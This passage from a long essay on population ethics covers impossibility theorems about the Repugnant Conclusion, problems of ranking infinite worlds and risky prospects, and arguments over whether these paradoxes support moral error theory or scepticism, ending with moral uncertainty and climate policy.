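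Michael St. Jules, commenting on the forum where Thornley presented the paper, suggested counting higher goods in full but squeezing the total of lower goods into a range smaller than one unit of h. A certain loss of one unit of h would still outweigh any gain in lower goods, but such a gain could justify a small enough risk of that loss. Thornley replied that this probably meets only weaker conditions, because his own conditions require a single small probability to be acceptable across a whole range of cases. Under St. Jules's formula, the more lower goods a world already contains, the less further ones add and the smaller the risk they can justify.

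St. Jules answered that the theorems depend heavily on this demand for uniformity, and that the demand is not very intuitive. This is a reasonable objection, because a condition that must hold with the same numbers whoever else exists comes close to assuming that those other people are irrelevant, which favours the total rule from the start. Thornley thinks that the total rule is the best available theory, and that we should accept even the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

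### Cowen's theorem about plural values

The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar impasse without any steps between welfare levels. Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, proves that no theory that ranks outcomes by weighing values can satisfy four axioms:

- The theory ranks all outcomes.
- Total welfare is one of the things that matter.
- Other things matter too, and no single value can outweigh all the others just by being present in a large enough quantity.
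- No value becomes negligible as it grows, so a large enough addition to it always makes a real difference.

Suppose one society has a culture worth 100 points and another has none, and we keep adding people with lives worth living to the second. If the second society's score would eventually pass the value of the first's culture, however high that value was, welfare outweighs everything else, which violates the third axiom. If its score levels off below 100, further welfare hardly counts, which violates the fourth.

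Cowen's result covers freedom, justice and any other value, as well as population size. But it is less surprising than Arrhenius's, because its last two axioms almost contradict each other on their own. Its third axiom also rules out lexical views directly, by forbidding any value from taking absolute priority, whereas Arrhenius's conditions exclude them only given an assumption about welfare levels.

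Unlike Arrhenius, Cowen also assumes completeness. He calls giving it up "a surrender, not a solution", arguing that the Repugnant Conclusion seems repugnant only because we thought we could compare the two populations. Parfit's last view avoids this complaint because it ranks A above Z and leaves gaps in the ranking only between populations that are more alike.

### From the theorem to our beliefs

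Logically, a transitive ranking cannot meet all five conditions, in their repaired form, if slight steps connect every pair of welfare levels. Arrhenius concludes that our considered beliefs are inconsistent and at least one of them is false. His conclusion needs the further premise that people who reflect carefully believe all five conditions.

Some people don't. The philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks a good theory should not favour the kind of trade-off that Arrhenius's theorems require, so he doesn't see them as an obstacle to views like his own. Someone might agree with him because of step 2, in which a trillion people fall into agony so that others can have excellent lives instead of drab ones. General Non-Extreme Priority leads to this trade through a series of slight losses, but a person who is certain that the trade is wrong can reason backwards and reject the condition.

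Some critics of Weak Non-Sadism answer Parfit by saying that enough drab lives can make an excellent world much worse. They may also think that adding a trillion people in agony to a large enough excellent world could do less damage than those drab lives. A similar theorem avoids this objection by requiring only that some group in agony be worse than any group with lives worth living when nobody else exists. But it needs a stronger form of Weak Quality Addition, in which the same number of excellent lives is enough whoever else exists. The average rule violates this stronger form.

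Arrhenius's theorem needs little information about welfare. He says that his conditions require only an ordering of lives from worse to better. Carlson notes that they require a little more, because calling a difference "slight" already involves comparing the sizes of differences. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, about combining individual rankings into a social one, depends on the fact that these rankings don't show whether one person is better off than another. Economists usually respond by allowing such comparisons. Arrhenius already allows them, and his result holds even if we can measure everyone's welfare exactly.

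The proof also needs to allow populations of any size, and the number of people involved grows quickly. Suppose each loss in step 1 needs only one gain to make up for it. Bringing one person from 100 to 99 then involves two people, bringing both of them to 98 involves four, and bringing everyone to 2 involves 2^98, or about 3 × 10^29. If each loss needs ten gains, the figure is about 10^102, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

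Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) show in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that a ranking with gaps can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and still meet the other conditions, if those conditions are restricted to populations of a realistic size. This may be all that climate policy requires. It doesn't help someone who believes Non-Elitism holds for populations of any size. But most people come to believe Non-Elitism by thinking about a few hundred or a few million people, and they may never have considered whether it holds for 10^29.

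## Does adding welfare still work for infinite populations and unlimited stakes?

The total rule ranks every pair of finite populations, but not every pair of infinite ones. Physicists take seriously the idea that space is infinite, and Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, add that on natural assumptions an infinite universe almost certainly contains infinitely many people.

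Suppose infinitely many people each have a welfare level of 10. Their total welfare is infinite, and it stays infinite whether you save a life and add 50 units or kill someone. So if the better outcome is the one with the larger sum, no finite act can make the world better or worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this problem infinitarian paralysis. If infinitely many other people have negative welfare, the world has no total, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

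A natural reply is to add up the differences an act makes instead of comparing totals. Saving the life adds 50 for one person and changes nothing for anyone else, so it makes the world better. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that many extensions of the total rule work this way. On these extensions, if we can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe, we can ignore the rest. They add that a serious problem remains, because in some improbable but physically possible scenarios we could predictably affect infinitely many people. A population axiology also has to rank worlds that differ for infinitely many people, even if no one could choose between them.

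### Why full impartiality conflicts with the Pareto principle

Number everyone who ever lives with the integers, and compare two worlds.

| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| W′ | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

W′ is better than W by the Pareto principle, because it is better for person 0 and worse for nobody. We can also get W′ by rearranging W so that each person gets the welfare level of the next person up. Person 0 gets person 1's level, person 1 gets person 2's, and so on in both directions. This changes only person 0's level, from 0 to 1. Full impartiality requires that rearranging who has which welfare level never makes an outcome better or worse. It therefore implies that W and W′ are equally good, which contradicts the Pareto principle.

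This cannot happen in a finite population, where rearranging welfare levels leaves the sum unchanged. The argument also doesn't depend on adding up welfare, so egalitarians and others who reject the total rule face the same conflict.

Hong and Russell repeat an example from Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero. Suppose there is exactly one person at each whole-number welfare level, positive and negative, including zero. If everyone gains one unit, there is again exactly one person at each level. Full impartiality therefore implies that the world is no better, although everyone in it is better off. Someone could accept this by holding that only the pattern of good and bad lives matters, not who lives them. Most writers on the subject keep the Pareto principle and weaken impartiality instead.

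### Rankings that nobody can write down

A weaker requirement is that swapping the welfare levels of finitely many people makes a world neither better nor worse. This does not imply that W and W′ are equally good, because turning one into the other requires rearranging the welfare levels of infinitely many people.

Economists usually study this question by ranking streams of welfare, one level for each generation in an endless sequence. In 1965, Diamond proved that no complete, transitive and continuous ranking can meet both the weaker requirement and the Pareto principle. Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes to every generation's welfare never reverse which of two streams ranks higher. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no ranking that meets both the requirement and the principle can come from giving each stream a number, as the three rules do for finite populations.

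Such rankings do exist, however, and *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) sketches Lars-Gunnar Svensson's 1980 proof. One stream counts as better than another if we can swap finitely many of its generations so that it is worse for no generation and better for at least one. This leaves most pairs unranked, but a theorem guarantees that we can extend any such ranking to a complete one.

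That theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which lets us pick one member from each of infinitely many sets even when we have no rule for picking. Bertrand Russell's example was choosing one sock from each of infinitely many pairs. With shoes we could always take the left one, but nothing distinguishes the two socks in a pair.

Zame proved that we cannot avoid this reliance. His argument is easiest to follow when each generation's welfare is either 0 or 1.

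1. Choose two streams, x and y, by flipping a fair coin for every generation. Suppose that there is a definite probability that x is better than y.
2. Swapping finitely many generations never affects which stream is better. By a standard theorem, an event with this feature has probability 0 or 1.
3. By symmetry, x and y are equally likely to be the better one. Both probabilities cannot be 1, so both are 0, and x and y are almost certainly equally good.
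4. Reverse the first generation's welfare in x. The new stream is just as random, so it is almost certainly as good as y, and therefore as good as x. But it differs from x only for one generation, so by the Pareto principle one of them is better.

There is therefore no definite probability. In 1970, assuming that a stronger set of axioms is consistent, Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers has a definite size, so no such ranking exists there. The model satisfies all the axioms that economists and analysts usually use, so nobody can prove from those axioms alone that the ranking exists. With the full axiom of choice the ranking exists, but Zame showed that nobody can define a particular ranking and prove from the standard axioms that it meets the requirements. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey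 set*, reached a similar result by a different method. A ranking that meets the two requirements either leaves some pairs unranked or has no explicit description.

Zame also claimed that almost all pairs of streams must be tied or unranked. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen 2025) showed that this is false, using a small change to Svensson's proof to get a ranking on which one stream is better in almost every pair. Zame's other theorems still hold, so the difficulty is that we cannot describe these rankings, even those that leave few pairs tied or unranked.

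These results give a precise meaning to the claim that ethics resists formalisation, and they support it better than Gödel's theorems do. Anyone who believes that any two infinite worlds are comparable, that the Pareto principle holds, and that swapping two people changes nothing has to accept that nobody could ever write out the correct ranking and prove that it has these features. But this conclusion follows from short, general principles of the kind particularists reject, and it depends on the assumption that any two worlds are comparable. Without that assumption, we can define in one sentence a ranking that meets the other two requirements, as Svensson's first step shows.

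Another way out is to weaken the Pareto principle. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) require only that a stream be better if it is worse for no generation and better for all but finitely many. They construct an explicit, fully impartial formula that meets this condition, provided that the possible welfare levels do not include a series ordered like the integers, with no lowest and no highest member. This excludes the example in which everyone gains one unit. It also excludes any scale on which welfare can take every value between two levels, because such a scale contains the series …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. On the excluded scales, no such formula exists, and nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that meets the conditions.

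When the possible levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, their formula favours the stream with fewer generations at level 1, breaks ties by fewer at level 2, and so on. A stream with everyone at 2 is better than a stream with one generation at 1 and all the others at 100. If infinitely many generations are at level 1, changes to the rest make no difference, even if infinitely many of them rise to 100. The formula is complete and fully impartial, but it ranks streams very differently from adding up welfare.

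### The comparisons that remain

The weaker form of impartiality has another drawback. It allows rankings that depend on the order in which we list people, which does not seem impartial at all. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, therefore use a different requirement. If we rearrange people in the same way in two worlds, the ranking of the two worlds stays the same. This allows W′ to be better than W, but it rules out completeness, as Amanda Askell had argued in 2018. A simplified version of the proof uses three worlds in which everyone not mentioned is at 0:

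- Even: people 2, 4, 6 and so on are at 1.
- Odd: people 1, 3, 5 and so on are at 1.
- Even without 2: people 4, 6, 8 and so on are at 1.

Suppose Even is better than Odd. Swapping person 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on turns each world into the other, so Odd is also better than Even, which is impossible. For the same reason, Odd cannot be better than Even. If the ranking is complete, the two worlds must be equally good. By a similar swap, Odd and Even without 2 are equally good. Even is then as good as Even without 2, although it is better for person 2 and worse for nobody.

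Goodman and Lederman give up completeness and ask how much we can still compare. They add up the differences in welfare between two worlds, person by person. One world is at least as good as another if the sum of the differences in its favour is zero or more, or grows without limit, whatever order we add them in. By this rule, W′ is better than W by 1, and a world improves if five people lose 100 units each and infinitely many gain 1.

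They prove that this is the best we can do if each world contains only finitely many different welfare levels and the ranking satisfies a premise much like Harsanyi's Independence axiom. The premise is that if one world is at least as good as another, this remains true after we average each of them, person by person, with the same third world. Their ranking includes every comparison found in any other ranking that meets these conditions. Egalitarians will reject this premise, and Goodman and Lederman show that without it, some rankings compare more pairs of worlds.

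Adding welfare still leaves large gaps in the ranking of infinite worlds. Suppose one world has infinitely many galaxies, each with a billion happy people and one miserable person, and a second world has the same people with the happy and miserable swapped. Moving from the first world to the second makes infinitely many people better off and infinitely many worse off, so adding welfare ranks neither world above the other. Yet most people would be as sure that the first is better as they are of anything in population ethics.

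### Repairs and what they cost

Some people suspect that the trouble comes from careless mathematics. A comment on the essay *On infinite ethics* cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that paradoxes about infinity arise when we do not specify how we approach the infinite case from finite ones. Overtaking rules do specify this. We list people or generations in a fixed order, and one world is better if its running total is higher from some point onwards. If we count the galaxies in the last example one after another, the first world is better by this rule.

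However, the result depends on the order in which we list people. Suppose one world has infinitely many people at welfare 1 and infinitely many at −1, and in another world the same people are all at 0. If we list two happy people for each miserable one, the running total grows without limit, and the mixed world comes out better. If we list two miserable people for each happy one, it comes out worse, although nobody's life has changed. Time provides a natural order for generations, but not for infinitely many people who are alive at once. Expansionism, which *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* treats as the leading approach, compares worlds within a region of space and time and then lets the region grow. This makes people's locations matter, so expansionism implies that we could improve a world by moving happy people closer together without making any of them happier.

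Discounting gives each later generation a smaller weight, so that the sum is finite as long as welfare levels have an upper limit. If each generation counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, giving one unit of welfare to every generation from the thousandth onwards is worth about 0.004, so it counts as worse than giving 0.01 to the first generation alone. In his 1928 study of saving, the mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote that preferring one generation to another came "merely from the weakness of the imagination". Discounting remains common in economics, but it gives up impartiality between generations.

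Hyperreal numbers extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones. Adding 1 to an infinite hyperreal makes it larger, so saving a life raises the total of an infinite world. To get a hyperreal total, we treat the whole sequence of running totals as one number, which requires a rule for which infinite sets of positions count as "most" of the sequence. If people's welfare levels are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The total is 1 if the odd positions count as most, and 0 if the even ones do. Nothing about the people determines which positions should count as most, and proving that such a rule exists requires a form of the axiom of choice.

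The last main repair is to put an upper limit on value, as Sakamoto's formula does. A limit does not help much with infinite populations, because a world with infinitely many happy people has already reached it, so once again saving another life makes no difference. It is more useful when every possible population is finite but there is no limit on how large it could be.

### The St Petersburg gamble

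In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. The expected winnings are ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the puzzle to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713.

*A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020) applies the game to welfare. In its example, only Ann and Bob exist, and the table gives their welfare levels under two prospects.

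| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect I: Ann and Bob | 2 each | 4 each | 8 each | … |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Prospect II: one of them, chosen at random, and the other | 4 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 16 and 2 | … |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 18 | … |

Under both prospects, Ann and Bob each have a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. The prospects are equally good for each person, so by the Pareto principle for prospects they are equally good overall. But in every column, the total is 2 units higher under prospect II. A total utilitarian who thinks that a prospect is better if it gives a better chance of reaching each total must therefore prefer prospect II. Adding welfare thus conflicts with the Pareto principle, from which Harsanyi derived it, even though there are only two people and every outcome is finite.

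If there is a limit to how good a life can be, this example fails, but Goodsell has another in which everyone who comes to exist has the same welfare level. God flips a coin until it lands tails, which takes n flips, and then presses a red or a blue button at random. Someone on Saturn has arranged that the blue button will create 2ⁿ people there. You must arrange for either the red or the blue button to create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. Your choice doesn't change any possible person's chance of existing. But if you choose red, there is a 1/2 chance of two new people, a 1/4 chance of four and so on. If you choose blue, the chances of four, eight and more are the same, but the 1/2 chance of two becomes a 1/2 chance of nobody. Red is therefore better if two such lives are better than none.

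What you should do on Jupiter therefore depends on what someone did on Saturn, even though neither planet affects the other. This weakens Parfit's objection that the average rule makes the welfare of the ancient Egyptians relevant to whether we should have children, because many other views on which the number of people matters also make distant events relevant, at least in cases like this one.

Hong and Russell prove a more general result for infinitely many people, which does not require measuring welfare with numbers or adding it up. They show that the Pareto principle for prospects conflicts with the principle that a prospect is better if it is certain to turn out better, given two further assumptions. The first is that large enough gains to some people can make up for a loss to others. The second is that a chance at a good enough prize can make up for losing an equal or smaller chance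 at another prize.

Ignoring very small probabilities, as is commonly suggested, leads to the same conflict. Suppose we treat a chance of one in a million as zero, and a million people each hold a ticket in a lottery for a cake. The lottery is then no better than nothing for any of them, so by the Pareto principle it is no better overall, even though someone is certain to get a cake.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

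*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that the difficulty with long odds is not specific to utilitarianism. In its example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers you a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and you almost certainly die at once.

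There are three possible responses. On a reckless theory, the last ticket, or something like it, is better than the first. On a timid theory, at some point no prize, however large, is worth a tiny drop in the probability of winning. The third response is to give up transitivity, as Temkin does, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

Total utilitarianism combined with expected value is reckless. It ranks the certain existence of ten billion people at welfare level 100 below a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of slightly more than 10^24 people at level 1 and otherwise nobody. This is harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion, since the huge population will almost certainly never exist.

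If we rank prospects by expected value, timidity is the same thing as bounded value. Bounding value has the strange result that the right choice can depend on how many happy people live in galaxies you will never affect. Suppose a world with total welfare s has value s / (s + 1,000), which never reaches 1. You can either add 1,000 units for certain or take an even chance of adding 3,000 or nothing. If nobody else exists, the certain option is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.375. If other people elsewhere already have a total of 100,000, the gamble is slightly better. Bounding the badness of suffering is even less attractive, because a billion more people in agony would make almost no difference to the value of a world that is already terrible enough.

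A reckless total utilitarian cannot set infinite worlds aside as too unlikely to matter. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory is "infinity-obsessed", because it ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any certain finite payoff. They also argue that anyone who maximises expected value under moral uncertainty and gives any credence to a reckless theory has to act recklessly. *On infinite ethics* points out that accepting this obsession does not help much, because the hard part is ranking the infinite outcomes and the gambles between them. The total rule gives no way to compare infinite worlds.

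## What would an inconsistency show about moral truth?

Suppose that all five of Arrhenius's conditions survive careful reflection and that the assumptions behind his proof are true. Then at least one condition is false, but the other four may be true, and so may almost everything else we believe about right and wrong. Several philosophers have suspected that such inconsistencies also threaten moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Moberger quotes McMahan as saying that problems about population challenge realism more than the usual arguments that objective values would be strange. Shelly Kagan wrote to Temkin that inconsistencies would be easier to accept without realism, since if morality is only a tool, perhaps "the best such tool is an inconsistent model". Neither of them gave up realism for this reason.

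Arrhenius worries that if a justified moral theory has to be consistent and our considered beliefs are not, perhaps we cannot justify any theory. But the total rule is consistent, and a theory that drops one of the conditions can be too. The worry arises only if a justified theory must agree with all our considered beliefs, which is more than we ask of theories in other fields. We need a further premise to show that there is no moral truth, or that we know none.

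### From one false condition to error theory

Moral error theory is the view that moral judgements are meant to state truths but none of them is true. Its defenders usually rely on metaphysics. Some argue that moral judgements presuppose reasons that apply to people regardless of what they want, and that no such reasons exist. Cowie's *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* instead starts from a conflict among moral claims. Sidgwick similarly feared that his dualism would undermine the whole system of ethics.

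1. If the five conditions are not all true, no moral claim is true.
2. They are not all true, because they are inconsistent.
3. So no moral claim is true.
4. When we make moral judgements, we try to state moral truths.
5. So everyone who makes a moral judgement is in error.

Most of the difficulty is in step 1, and Cowie rejects two defenses of it. One compares the conditions with 1 + 1 = 2. If a trustworthy mathematician convinced you that you do not know that 1 + 1 = 2, you would probably conclude that you know no mathematics at all. Similarly, if we do not know the five conditions, perhaps we know nothing about morality. But there could still be moral truths that nobody knows.

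The other defence treats the conditions as the foundation that explains why other moral claims are true, so an inconsistency among the conditions would affect those claims too. Cowie replies that conditions like Non-Elitism are too specific to explain much, and that utilitarianism or Kant's moral law would be a better candidate for the foundation. Even if ordinary moral thinking did treat the conditions as its foundation, we could respond to the inconsistency by changing how we think.

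Cowie's own defence is that the conditions belong to the concept of goodness. He borrows a theory from the philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, who think that some moral claims are true simply because of what moral concepts are. One example is that humiliating people purely for pleasure is to some extent wrong. They suggest four marks of such a truth:

- If it is true, it is necessarily true.
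- Someone who rejects it is probably using a different concept.
- Denying it baffles people who understand the words.
- Understanding the concepts is enough to know it.

Cowie thinks that Egalitarian Dominance has these marks as clearly as the example does, and that the other conditions are good candidates too. The other conditions are more complicated to state, but a simple claim about killing also becomes complicated when it is stated formally.

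The five conditions contradict one another and cannot all be true, so Cowie claims only that they hold if anything is better than anything else. Similarly, the concept of God includes benevolence, but this shows only that God is benevolent if God exists. Since the five conditions cannot all hold, nothing is better than anything else, just as nothing is a round square.

We could try to escape the inconsistency by denying one condition and keeping the other four. Cowie answers that a sincere person who understands the conditions may be unable to deny any of them. He also considers saying that each consistent set of conditions has an equal claim to be true, but every such set leaves out something that seems obvious. Or we could replace goodness with a similar concept, goodness*, defined so that one condition fails. Cowie doubts that this solves the problem, but admits he cannot say exactly what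 is wrong with it.

This last reply is stronger than Cowie allows. Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell showed that the ordinary concept of a set leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians responded by adopting more careful axioms, and they kept nearly all of their earlier results. If the concept of goodness is also defective, a repaired concept might preserve almost every judgement we care about.

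The conditions also seem unlikely to be conceptual truths. Weak Quality Addition rules out total utilitarianism, and Weak Non-Sadism rules out the average rule. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that denying a conceptual truth should seem "almost crazy". Moberger points out that supporters of these theories may be wrong but do not seem crazy.

Moberger also asks why we should trust a controversial theory about concepts more than our firmest moral convictions. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau count it as a conceptual truth that it is at least somewhat wrong to torture people because they have inconvenienced you, but on Cowie's view this is false. Cowie himself says that their four marks will probably persuade only people who already sympathise with the theory. He also allows that his argument might show only that claims about goodness are false, not that claims about right and wrong action are. The argument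 also depends on the theorem, and if Carlson is right that slight steps do not connect every pair of welfare levels, the five conditions are consistent.

### Whether every moral theory is equally hard to believe

The usual objection to error theory is that its consequences are unbelievable. If no moral claim is true, it is not true that the Holocaust was wrong. In *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory* (2023), Cowie replies that everyone else has to accept troubling claims too, which error theorists avoid because they accept no moral claims at all. He argues that if the two sides are about equally hard to believe, other advantages of error theory, such as its simpler account of what exists, can decide between them.

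One of Cowie's examples is the trolley problem. Many people think you may divert a runaway trolley that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill one, but may not push someone in front of it to stop it. The philosopher Frances Kamm has proposed a principle that fits these judgements. Cowie argues that it relies on a distinction that seems no more important than whether someone acts on a Wednesday or a Sunday. His other main example is population ethics, where we have to reject at least one of Arrhenius's conditions.

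In April 2025, the philosopher Samuel Kahn replied in *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory*. He accepts that we have strong intuitions that the day of the week does not matter, but thinks most people have no intuitions about Kamm's technical distinction. Since her principle fits the cases, the distinction may well matter. He also finds a logical mistake in the population example. Cowie says that anyone who rejects Egalitarian Dominance must hold that a perfectly equal population is never better than a worse-off one of the same size. But rejecting a claim about all populations commits us only to at least one exception, which is much easier to believe, especially if the exception involves a population of unimaginable size.

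Kahn also denies that error theorists avoid the troubling claims. If a realist has to reject some obvious moral claim, error theorists reject it too, because they reject every moral claim. If a realist has to accept that you may push someone in front of the trolley, error theorists have to accept that doing so is not wrong.

Neither position forbids pushing in the trolley case, but only the realist permits it, since error theorists deny that anything is permitted or forbidden. So Cowie is right that some troubling permissions and recommendations come only from realism. But error theorists also have to deny that the Holocaust was wrong, and almost everyone is surer that it was wrong than they are of any judgment about trolleys or enormous populations. Kahn therefore has the stronger argument, and the original objection to error theory stands.

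### Whether the theorems undermine moral knowledge

Cowie has since used paradoxes to argue for moral scepticism, the view that we have no moral knowledge. His *A New Case for Moral Skepticism*, which *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted in May 2025 according to his Durham University staff page, offers an alternative to the usual sceptical arguments. Those appeal to moral disagreement or to explanations of our moral beliefs that do not require the beliefs to be true.

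Arrhenius had already outlined a sceptical argument. The beliefs behind his conditions are as carefully considered as any moral beliefs we have. If even those beliefs are unreliable, it seems we should distrust all our other moral beliefs.

Moberger tests this argument against two other cases. If someone proved that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 are inconsistent, we would have no idea how we had gone wrong, and we would stop trusting our sense of arithmetic. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, we can be almost certain of each ticket that it will lose, but those trillion beliefs cannot all be true. Nobody concludes that we are bad at judging lottery tickets, because all but one of the beliefs are true.

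Moberger thinks an inconsistency in our beliefs about lottery tickets is less shocking than one in arithmetic because we know from the start that our reasons for expecting a ticket to lose are not conclusive, whereas our reasons for believing that 2 + 2 = 4 seem to be. The number of beliefs does not explain the difference, since a proof that the first million sums of this kind are inconsistent would be just as shocking as a proof that a few are. An inconsistency is a reason for general scepticism only if the beliefs have survived scrutiny, seem equally compelling, and rest on reasons that seem conclusive.

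Moberger argues that no population theorem meets this standard. In one of Arrhenius's simpler theorems, the Quality Addition condition rules out the total rule. Many specialists reject this condition, and Huemer's explanations of the intuition about Z would also explain the condition's appeal. The Non-Sadism condition in the same theorem is much harder to doubt. When one belief in an inconsistent set is weaker than the others and rests on different intuitions, we can reject it without losing confidence in the rest. We may even be able to use the rest as premises against it.

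Like the particularists, Moberger suggests that a condition covering every possible population could be false in a few strange cases and still be nearly true. Exceptions to Newton's mechanics didn't lead anyone to doubt that apples fall. Likewise, a false condition would give us no reason to doubt our judgements about particular populations, such as Sweden's today and during the Black Death.

The lottery comparison makes our moral judgement look better than it is. One false belief in five is a much worse record than one in a trillion, especially for principles that people have examined so carefully. The theorem also applies to particular populations, so at least one judgement about a particular comparison must be false. But the proof may need 10^29 people or more, and errors about such populations are little evidence about whether we can recognise cruelty.

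Moberger's other objection is that the argument would spread to most of philosophy. He takes an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in which "free will" means being able both to do something and to refrain from doing it. These five claims cannot all be true:

- Free will is impossible if the past and the laws of nature determine everything we do.
- Free will is also impossible if they do not.
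- If free will is impossible either way, it does not exist.
- If free will does not exist, nobody is morally responsible for anything.
- Some people are morally responsible for what they do.

Moberger thinks these claims are about as compelling as Arrhenius's conditions, and that puzzles about personal identity, induction and the mind have a similar structure. If such conflicts proved that our intuitions are generally unreliable or our concepts incoherent, little of philosophy would survive. Philosophers normally respond by examining the individual claims. Harry Frankfurt, for example, challenged the claim about responsibility with a counterexample, and he was not trying to defend ethics against scepticism.

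Moberger acknowledges that this objection does not identify the faulty step in the sceptical argument. A determined sceptic could accept the wider conclusion, and many philosophers already deny that free will exists. But someone who concludes that philosophical intuitions are unreliable has reason to distrust the argument for that conclusion, because it relies on such intuitions too.

Arrhenius also suggests that the theorems may support non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes, such as approval, rather than beliefs. Attitudes presumably cannot contradict one another logically. They can conflict only by favouring incompatible actions, and nobody will ever have to choose between the populations in the theorems. We could therefore worry less about the inconsistency.

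Moberger replies that wanting to worry less is no evidence for non-cognitivism. If it were, it would also support non-cognitivism about personal identity and material objects, since puzzles about them cause no trouble in everyday life. Realists can also explain the inconsistency as easily as non-cognitivists can. Even if there are truths about enormous populations, we should expect people who have never dealt with such populations to make conflicting judgements about them. For the same reason, Kagan's idea that morality is an inconsistent tool explains nothing here that human error does not.

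### Acting without knowing which condition is false

A more modest conclusion is that we do not know which condition to reject. Suppose you were 95 per cent sure of each of four conditions and 80 per cent sure of Weak Quality Addition, and treated all five as independent. Once you learn that at least one is false, your confidence in Weak Quality Addition should fall to about 43 per cent, and in each of the others to about 86 per cent. If you had been 95 per cent sure of each of the five, your confidence in each should fall to about 78 per cent. These are large drops, but they affect only these conditions and the beliefs that depend on them.

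We still have to make choices that affect how many people will live. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, argue against following the theory you find most likely. If that theory has a probability of only 10 per cent, you may choose an option that you are 90 per cent sure is much worse. They study a different method, which they call expected moral value, where you multiply an option's value under each theory by the probability of that theory and add up the results.

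Suppose you are 99 per cent sure of the average rule and 1 per cent sure of the total rule, and you can add one person at welfare level 10 to N people at 50. Adding the person raises the total by 10 whatever N is, but lowers the average by 40 / (N + 1). With ten existing people, the expected change is 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 40/11, or about −3.5. With a thousand, it is about +0.06, so the method recommends adding the person even though you are almost certain that this makes things worse.

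Greaves and Ord prove that this happens for any probability of the total rule above zero, if the population is large enough. The same is true when the competing theories count only people who already exist or who will exist anyway. They find the same pattern in decisions about reducing the risk of human extinction and about settling other planets.

The example treats one unit of average welfare as equal in value to one unit of total welfare, but neither theory provides a way to compare them. If a unit on the average rule counts a million times as much, the method recommends adding the person only when there are about 400 million people or more. A different exchange rate changes how large the population must be, but the method still recommends adding the person once the population is large enough.

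Greaves and Ord also offer a rough calculation for extinction. They suppose that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and that people now alive can reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare. On average, this saves 700 million future lives and sacrifices welfare equal to that of 7 million lives. The net gain under the total rule is 99 times the loss under a theory that counts only existing people. The method therefore recommends the sacrifice if your probability for the total rule is more than about 1 per cent of your probability for the other theory. This assumes that an existing person's welfare has the same value under both theories. If we instead choose scales that give the theories equal influence, the total rule needs a higher probability to prevail.

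Greaves and Ord's result has other limits. If you also give some probability to critical-level rules, you end up following one of them instead of the total rule. For example, giving 40 per cent to the total rule and 10 per cent to a critical level of 10 has the same effect as giving 50 per cent to a critical level of 2. If future lives would be below that level, the method favours fewer of them. They also leave out theories with gaps or cycles, such as Nebel's and Temkin's, which are among the most serious attempts to avoid the paradoxes.

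The method also leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Even if you are almost certain that the total and critical-level rules are false, it implies that you should prefer some enormous population of lives barely above your combined critical level to any given population of excellent lives. Greaves and Ord compare this with a mugger who has no weapon but promises you a reward as large as you like if you hand over your wallet. As with the devil's tickets, maximising expected value means taking the long shot. Greaves and Ord accept that some readers will reject the method because of results like these, but would prefer to change it only for tiny probabilities of enormous gains. Their result shows that the method gives the most influence to theories on which the value at stake can grow without limit, but it is not evidence that the total rule is true.

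### Whether climate policy depends on the choice of theory

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has said that the choice between total and average welfare greatly affects conclusions about climate policy, a concern Broome shares. Policymakers usually ignore effects on population size, perhaps because adding happy people seems neither good nor bad. But if all outcomes are comparable, treating such additions as neutral leads to a contradiction. Adding a billion people at welfare level 1 and adding a billion at level 100 would each leave the world as good as before, so the two additions would be equally good, yet adding the people at 100 is clearly better.

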